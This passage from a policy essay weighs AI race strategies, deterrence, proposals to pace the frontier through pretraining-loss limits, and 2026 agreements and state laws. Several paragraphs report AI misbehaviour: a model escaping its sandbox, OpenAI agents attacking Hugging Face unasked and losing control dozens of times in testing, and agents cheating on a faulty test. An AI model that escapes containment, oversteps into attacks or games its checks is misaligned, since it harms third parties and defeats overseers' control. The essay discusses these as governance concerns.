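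Months might not be enough either. METR's evaluators took about 11 weeks to judge how fast Anthropic's research was going, even with the company's permission. A foreign intelligence agency would have to make a similar judgement from outside, for several companies at once. It would also have to disable enough of their data centres to matter, since a company can move copies of a model between them.

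Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND object that halting a project leaves a country about as badly off as having it sabotaged, so it might as well continue and hope to succeed. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat of sabotage is still useful, because the racing country would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres and would reveal its intentions if it refused to negotiate. They also recommend gradual escalation and systems for checking compliance, which could later support an enforceable agreement.

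These measures make the threat more credible, but they create more chances for a dangerous mistake. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that if companies became good at resisting cyberattacks, missiles would be the only way left to stop their projects. They also expect deterrence to be temporary, because better algorithms and chips will eventually let developers make dangerous progress without huge data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM may gain countries only a few years, but argue that countries would be tempted to attack one another's projects with or without it.

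### The case against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out four assumptions behind the view that a country should race to AGI:

1. Developers can build AGI soon.
2. A country that controls AGI while its competitors do not gains a decisive strategic advantage.
3. A country's security and prosperity depend heavily on who gets that advantage.
4. Some other country is already racing or is likely to.

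They first argue that racing is a bad idea even if all four are true. Making AI follow its developers' intentions would prevent only one of the catastrophes considered. People could still misuse an obedient AGI, a frightened rival could start a war, society could collapse after a series of shocks, or people could gradually hand control to AI. Racing also leaves less time for safety research. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models.

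They then question the second assumption. Suppose AI capability comes in numbered levels. A country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29, so being far ahead would matter more than reaching any particular level first.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the beliefs that justify a race also make it self-defeating. To justify racing, a government must believe that superintelligence can defeat a nuclear power. Its rivals, if equally well informed, will believe the same and may attack before the project is finished. They will hold back only if they don't understand the danger, don't know about the project or think they can win. If they don't understand the danger, they aren't racing, so there is no race to win. Hiding such a large project would be difficult. If they think they can win, the race is close and nobody has time for safety.

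Winning could be dangerous too. An AI that could overpower the Chinese army could also overpower the American one if it escaped control. If it stayed under control, the few people in charge of it would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens, which would threaten the democracy that the race was supposed to protect.

Both papers put illustrative numbers on a country's choices. A higher number means a better outcome for that country.

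| Outcome | Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum | Katzke and Futerman |
|---|---|---|
| Neither country races | 3 | 10 |
| Only this country races | 3 | 2 |
| Both countries race | 1 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 |

With Katzke and Futerman's numbers, a country should hold back unless it thinks its rival is at least 89 per cent likely to race. With Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's numbers, racing is never worse than holding back and is better if the rival races, so a country with any doubt about its rival should race. Their argument therefore depends on their claim that racing makes the rival more likely to race. With their numbers, holding back is better only if racing makes the rival more than one and a half times as likely to race, for example by raising the chance from 40 per cent to more than 60 per cent. If the rival is more than two thirds likely to race anyway, holding back can't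 be better.

The numbers in both papers are illustrative, but comparing them shows that much of the disagreement is about how bad winning would be. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* also argues that self-interest could lead countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence.

### Replies from those who want democracies to lead

Anthropic's Dario Amodei argues that democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. In the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he called for a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". He has since warned that because AI can help build smarter AI, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". If he is right, a democracy that holds back might never catch up.

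Aschenbrenner explains why losing to a dictatorship could be worse than losing an ordinary arms race. Past dictators needed soldiers and police, who could rebel. A dictator with superintelligence could replace them with obedient machines, use AI to find every dissenter, and stay in power permanently. This is a serious reply to Katzke and Futerman, because a government might reasonably accept some risk of war or of losing control of AI to avoid permanent tyranny.

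In Katzke and Futerman's example, the United States thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it, and that there is a 20 per cent chance China will build superintelligence if the United States holds back. It considers the two outcomes equally bad. A government concerned only with national survival would then go ahead. An agreement would change its decision only if it reduced the chance that China builds superintelligence to below 10 per cent.

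Aschenbrenner doubts that any agreement could do this. A country that secretly builds a few more nuclear weapons gains little when others have thousands, but one that cheats on an AI agreement could gain everything if a lead of months is decisive. Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could detect a superintelligence project because it would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI. That looks less likely now that the same models write software for customers and help with AI research, and developers can train some frontier models with fairly modest computing power.

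There is also a case that slowing down would not help safety much. Researchers may need more capable models to learn how to control them, and may need AI's help with the research, so a slowdown could delay safety research too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that agreements between countries, new laws and public debate also reduce risk, and that better AI can speed these up only so much.

Amodei's argument supports keeping authoritarian states behind more strongly than it supports going as fast as possible. If a democracy built powerful AI first with a lead of three months, China would still have it soon after. A democracy can lengthen its lead without cutting safety work by protecting its models and limiting chip exports. But it would still have to show that it could prevent abuses of power at home.

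### Whether China's government is racing

In 2024, Aschenbrenner expected China to start racing to AGI once the Communist Party understood the stakes. He did not claim that it was already racing, and the public evidence since then doesn't show that it has started.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher, concluded in 2025 that neither China's public statements nor the known evidence on its investment and use of resources showed that it was racing to AGI. He found that American companies, officials and commentators had created and promoted almost all of the story that China was racing to superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, from October 2026, reaches a similar judgement, noting that neither China nor the United States has imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race.

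Chinese developers have published the weights of their best models, which also fits this view, since a government seeking a secret lead would be unlikely to want them released. On 26 September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a formal dialogue on AI, with a session planned for November. The agreement is weaker evidence, because rivals in an arms race also negotiate.

Some evidence points the other way. NBC News reported in October 2025 that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence. If the distillation that American agencies allege happened, it would show that Chinese companies badly want to catch up, but not that the state has started a programme to dominate the world. China's small supply of advanced chips is also weak evidence of its intentions, since export controls and manufacturing problems would limit the supply whatever China intended.

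The findings of 2025 and 2026 make it hard to defend racing on the ground that China has already begun, although they come mostly from public sources read by outsiders, and a secret project remains possible. American behaviour has also been inconsistent. Trump wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" in September 2026, but his administration has allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A stronger argument for racing is that China might start later, but an openly declared American race would make that more likely.

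### How the strategies compare at different lags

The table shows how each strategy fares when the nearest rival country is three months, one year or three years behind. In late 2026 China was somewhere between three months and one year behind. Faster research would make each lag more dangerous, because the same lag would mean a larger gap in capability.

| Strategy | Three months | One year | Three years |
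|---|---|---|---|
| Race to superintelligence | Leaves no time for a six-month safety pause, and is decisive only in a very fast explosion | Leaves six months after such a pause, which may be too little to dominate a nuclear power | Could open a gap like that of the Gulf War, if nobody steals the models or attacks first |
| Merge into one project | Disruption from the merger could cost the whole lead | Could lengthen the lead if China does not respond in kind | Adds little that the leader needs, and concentrates power |
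| Deter a bid for dominance | Rivals have less to fear, unless the explosion is very fast | Works if rivals can find and disrupt the project in time | Rivals have a strong reason to strike early |
| Compete through adoption and open models | Works, because price and usefulness can matter more than the lag | Gives the leader an edge in difficult work, while cheaper models still win many users | Gives the leader a strong position, which it could waste by adopting AI slowly |
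| Decline to race | Both sides could catch up fairly soon if the other cheated, unless the explosion is very fast | The leader can afford to slow down, but the follower needs proof that it has | The leader can slow down a great deal, but the follower has little reason to trust it without inspections |

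## Coordination and regulation when many developers are near the frontier

A country or company that gives up racing needs some assurance that others will hold back too. If only two developers could reach the frontier, they could monitor each other. But in late 2026 at least half a dozen developers were within a year of the frontier, and a limit that the leaders observe lasts only until the closest developer not observing it catches up.

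### What a partial pause buys

Suppose three leading companies pause at a certain level of capability. The nearest company outside the pause, which publishes its models' weights, is four months behind and keeps advancing at the leaders' previous pace. If it learns nothing from them, it passes that level after four months. By month 12, anyone can download a model eight months of progress beyond that level. Without the pause, the leaders would have been twelve months beyond it, so the pause has set the frontier back by four months.

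Extending the pause doesn't delay the frontier any further, because the outsider is always four months behind where the leaders would have been. Slowing down causes the same delay as stopping. If the leaders halve their speed, the outsider catches them in month 8, and the frontier is again four months behind schedule. The leaders can delay the frontier by no more than the lag of the closest developer that doesn't join them.

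A company that pauses alone may barely delay progress at the frontier. OpenAI's training pause in the summer of 2026 could hardly slow the frontier, because Anthropic was ahead in the public rankings. The pause could still reduce the chance of another accident like the one that prompted it. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that an unreleased model had escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it.

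The answer changes if the outsider relied on the leaders' releases, for example by training on their models' answers. The table shows what happens when none, half or all of its progress depends on having better models to learn from. The answer also depends on whether the leaders already sell models at the limit or withhold everything better than the outsider's own model.

| Share of the outsider's progress that depends on the leaders | Models at the limit are on sale | The leaders withhold them |
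|---|---|---|
| None | Reaches the limit in month 4 and is 8 months past it by month 12 | The same |
| Half | Reaches the limit in month 4 and is 4 months past it by month 12 | Reaches the limit in month 8 and is 2 months past it by month 12 |
| All | Reaches the limit in month 4 and stops there | Stays 4 months short of the limit |

An outsider that depends entirely on the leaders' models never passes the limit, so the leaders can pause for as long as they like. An outsider that depends on them only partly can copy the models on sale at full speed, and slows down only once it has matched them. Withholding strong models therefore makes a pause last longer, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to check that the leaders have stopped.

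Nobody has measured which row fits the Chinese developers best. If the leaders stop at the level of their unreleased models, the limit is further from any follower, and the Chinese developers' lag may be longer than four months.

### Amodei's plan for pacing the frontier

By September 2026 the heads of the leading companies were discussing a joint slowdown. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff the company might coordinate a voluntary safety pause with its rivals. Siddiqui thought agreement might be hard to reach. Within days Anthropic's Dario Amodei published the most detailed plan.

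In June, Amodei had already called for mandatory testing of advanced models for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes two developments that then convinced him testing was not enough. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers.

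He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Researchers would have learned little from them about the dangers of later models. Current models can do both, so researchers can now study these behaviors, and he believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk.

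The plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee. They check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess how it trains models as well as the finished models.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
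3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The first two steps could not give the leaders a year or two to work on safety if an independent follower were four months behind. Amodei therefore wants to keep followers further back. He wants the United States to maintain export controls, and *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists three bills on chips that he supports. Each month these measures add to the follower's lag is another month that the leaders can spend on safety without losing their lead.

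*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) sets out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and he doesn't want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. He still considers a complete halt infeasible and undesirable.

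Amodei also hopes that good practice will spread without legislation. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and finds that those companies then take more interest in the practice. This can work only on companies that compete for the same people, so it gives a developer in Beijing little reason to change.

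Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic has to race to set this example, so it pushes others to race too, towards standards he considers woefully inadequate. Amodei admits that being ahead accelerates the whole field and that a company can influence its rivals from second place, which weakens the safety case for leading.

Others doubt that Amodei is the right person to set the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race among unregulated companies is dangerous, but asks whether the industry should police itself at all. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. A slowdown that applied equally to every company would tend to preserve their ranking, which benefits the leader. This is a good reason for someone else to set the limits and judge whether companies have kept to them, though it doesn't make the proposal wrong.

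### A common limit on pretraining loss

The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) quotes the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying in December, "We must establish a stopping point." To agree on a limit, developers need a way to tell when they have reached it, and Pachocki proposed using pretraining loss together with other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross a first limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning. They would then set a new limit and a new milestone.

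Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when OpenAI's loss falls to between 0.70 and 0.68. At the recent rate of improvement that Cotra and Denain calculated, the company's best unreleased model in November was about two and a half months from 0.70 and four months from 0.68. A limit meant to take effect before those capabilities arrive would have to be ready very soon.

The proposal has one clear advantage over a limit on training compute. A METR employee whom Mowshowitz quotes pointed out that much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently. A developer with better algorithms can build a stronger model without exceeding a compute limit, but that model will usually have a lower loss.

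Kaplan, replying for Anthropic on 4 December, welcomed the idea of shared measures but saw three drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. The first is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning. Three versions of Claude Sonnet would have counted as equally advanced under such a limit, although they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the reply.

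The second drawback is that developers can change a model's loss without changing what the model can do, by altering how they train it or how they format the test. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example. Loss depends on the probability a model assigns to each piece of text it predicts. A company could build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model would assign zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its loss would be infinite and it would never reach the limit. Auditors would spot this trick at once, but they might miss subtler ones. To catch those, they would need to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out abilities the company had hidden.

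Even a good auditor would find some changes hard to classify. For instance, a company might switch to predicting several words at once because the method works better rather than to get around the rule.

Kaplan's third drawback is that developers who could not improve pretraining would work more on reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous. Vaid's agents cheated to pass a faulty test, which illustrates the general problem of rewarding high scores. Lorica (2026) adds in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that companies could use the interval to find better training methods.

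Larsen and colleagues call such unused discoveries an overhang. Suppose half of the leaders' progress comes from better algorithms, and they continue that research during a four-month stop. When they resume, they have two months of progress ready to use, so the stop delays the frontier by perhaps two months instead of four. If a follower steals the unused methods, it can jump ahead too. Larsen and colleagues would therefore limit both training runs and research on algorithms.

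They still think a limit on loss would be better than nothing, as long as a reasonable third party judged compliance. Delay has value even if some of it is later lost, and companies could improve a standard once one existed. But they also think reinforcement learning alone may be enough to turn today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher. If so, the limit could fail to stop what Amodei most wants to prevent.

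Critics have suggested other limits. Davidmanheim wanted all training to stop until developers had agreed on rules. In a reply to Davidmanheim, Zach Stein-Perlman preferred caps on computing power or, failing that, deployment lags, which are compulsory waits before a company can use a new model. Both would also create overhangs, since a company could return its chips to research or release a backlog of models as soon as the rule ended. A cap would have to be severe, because by Tadepalli's formula, halving a developer's research computing power slows its software progress by only about 27 per cent.

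Kaplan would combine measures of a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Gaming all three would be harder than gaming one. Developers would find it harder to agree on where to set the limits, though, because a model could pass on one measure and fail on another.

### What companies and governments have agreed

None of these proposals was in force in early December 2026. The table lists agreements and American state laws that were in force or soon would be.

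| Measure | Whom it binds | Whom it misses | Unreleased models |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence, 29 September 2026 | Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, by promise only | All other developers, including every Chinese one | Covered, because the controls apply during training |
| US–China incident hotline, September 2026 | The two governments | Companies and all other countries | Only if a government learns of the incident |
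| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, 9 November 2026 | Six countries and ten companies, by promise only | The United States, China, Google and Meta | Largely left to the signatories |
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | Frontier developers, with the heaviest duties on those with revenue above $500 million | Developers below its computing threshold | Covered, through assessments of the risks of internal use |
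| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Smaller developers | Partly covered, through incident reports |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Smaller developers | Partly covered, depending on what auditors examine |

The Accord calls for four layers of control at each company (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, including whether they break into systems in unintended ways. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, an independent outside party checks it again, and a board committee receives all the reports. The signatories also promised to meet regularly to develop safety standards.

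The layers cover unreleased models better than most laws do, but the Accord creates no legal duties and sets no limit on capability or speed. President Trump called it "morally binding" and told companies to police themselves. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei considered it only "a start", while David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Altman has since suggested that the talks promised in the Accord could cover limits on loss. Those talks are the most direct route from the Accord to a pacing agreement, though the best open-weight developers would still be outside it.

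The US-China hotline came out of a Chinese state visit to Washington. It could keep either government from mistaking a runaway AI agent for a deliberate attack, which matters if each is watching for signs that the other is about to win. But a government can pass on only what it knows, so the hotline depends on domestic rules that make companies report accidents.

The Paris Call covers more countries than the Accord. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reported that the signatories, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common risk limits.

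Of these measures, only the state laws legally bind companies. California requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, protects employees who report dangers, and makes developers report critical incidents within 15 days. They must also send the state regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. New York will require reports within 72 hours and can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois goes furthest in checking compliance. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes its law as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

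California's law has a weakness its drafters could not easily have foreseen. It counts a model as a frontier model only if training took more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer. A company that has trained one model above this threshold is still a frontier developer under the law, but the duties for each frontier model don't apply to its models below the threshold, however capable they are. Caputo (2025) had warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that laws on frontier AI largely assumed that models would improve through bigger pretraining runs, even as companies were turning to other methods.

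Ordinary law can also apply to unreleased models once they do harm. On 16 November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that it had lost control of its agents at least 80 times during testing. The Rupture Brief reports that the case includes the attack on Hugging Face, which by the state's account lasted more than two days. Although a lawsuit comes after the damage, the prospect of one gives every developer with assets in California a reason to be careful.

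None of these measures limits how capable a model may become, and it is unclear whether any would stop a developer in Beijing from publishing the weights of a dangerous model.

### Controls for a crowded frontier

Some controls weaken as the number of developers grows, while others hardly depend on it. Agreements between leaders are the most fragile, because one additional capable developer outside the agreement is enough to undo them. Embedded evaluators hold up slightly better because they let the members of an agreement trust one another, though they can't see what an outsider is doing.

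In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff employee-like access. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Amodei compares the arrangement to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering four organisations, including METR. An evaluator inside both companies could warn quickly if either broke a shared limit. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can pace themselves without a formal agreement if each would soon notice the other speeding up, so these warnings may be the most valuable thing evaluators provide. But at six evaluators per developer, covering twenty developers would take 120 people with rare skills, and all twenty developers would have to let them in.

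Even if many companies build models, very few make advanced chips, so governments can reach developers who don't cooperate by regulating the chipmakers. Cloud providers are a second bottleneck, since developers without their own data centres must rent computing power. Requiring providers to identify customers who use very large amounts of it would also provide missing information about Chinese companies' use of American chips.

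Better algorithms gradually weaken controls on chips. A training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 30,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips roughly three months if it uses 40 per cent of their capacity. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, 10,000 chips will be enough to train an equally good model in the same time after one year, and about 3,300 after two. Regulators would have to watch ever smaller clusters, many of which would be doing something harmless. Controls on chips therefore delay developers who are behind but can't exclude them permanently.

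Rules that apply only to companies above a certain revenue work with any number of large developers, because they cover each new one automatically, and they exempt small firms. But revenue is a poor sign of danger. A developer that gives its models away may earn little, and so may a well-funded start-up that keeps its models for its own research. Combining a revenue threshold with tests of what a model can do would catch more of these cases, if someone runs the tests before release.

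Hardening society against misuse works whoever builds the models. Software companies can fix security flaws, hospitals can prepare for outbreaks, and banks can make fraud harder. Defenders can use the leaders' models to see what anyone will be able to download some months later. When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, defenders knew what kind of attacks to expect from later open models. Amodei thinks carefully built AI will be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly. But defenders must finish their repairs before open models catch up, and some dangers, such as an engineered virus, are much harder to defend against than a software flaw.

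### Competition law and open weights

Rivals that all wanted a pacing agreement would still face a legal obstacle. American competition law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise by three competitors to delay better products could look like one. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support.

The legal risk of coordination depends on its form. Sharing methods for testing safety is less risky than agreeing when to release a model. Kaplan describes Pachocki's limits as ones each company could adopt on its own, which may be safer than a joint contract, although companies that first negotiated the limits together could still face legal questions. A law that set the same limits for everyone would remove most of the risk and would also bind companies that refused to join an agreement.

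Supporters of pacing also value the competition that antitrust law protects. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, call for shared safety standards and for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They also credit competition with giving people choice and helping to prevent concentrated power. An antitrust exemption broad enough to let the leaders slow down together might also let them keep prices high or agree on standards that newcomers can't meet.

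Open weights are a harder constraint, because no later agreement can recall a model that thousands of people have already copied. Some people see this as an advantage. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, but thinks safety policy is handing control of a foundational technology to a few private companies. He gives the example of Anthropic's limits on AI research, which let the company silently worsen its product's answers to people who seemed to be training competing systems. Anthropic reversed course after researchers objected, but Konwinski thinks the deeper problem was its assumption that the decision was its to make.

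Konwinski also argues that openness makes technology safer. Medicine and aviation improved because many people could find and correct mistakes. The internet could have become a closed network owned by telephone and computer companies, but engineers such as Vint Cerf and Tim Berners-Lee kept its foundations open. The universities that produced much of the research behind modern AI can no longer work with the best systems. He proposes a research commons with public and philanthropic money, frontier-scale computing power and access to state-of-the-art models.

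This is a strong argument against letting the leaders write and judge their own rules, but a weaker one for publishing the weights of every model, since an error in a web standard did not give anyone the means to make a virus. A well-funded commons that published everything would also shorten the lag, and therefore the longest pause the leaders could achieve. Konwinski himself does not support openness at all costs. A commons could instead let outside scientists study the strongest models on its own servers, which would provide much of the error correction without releasing the weights. Someone would have to decide which scientists to admit, but that could be a public body rather than a company with a product to sell.
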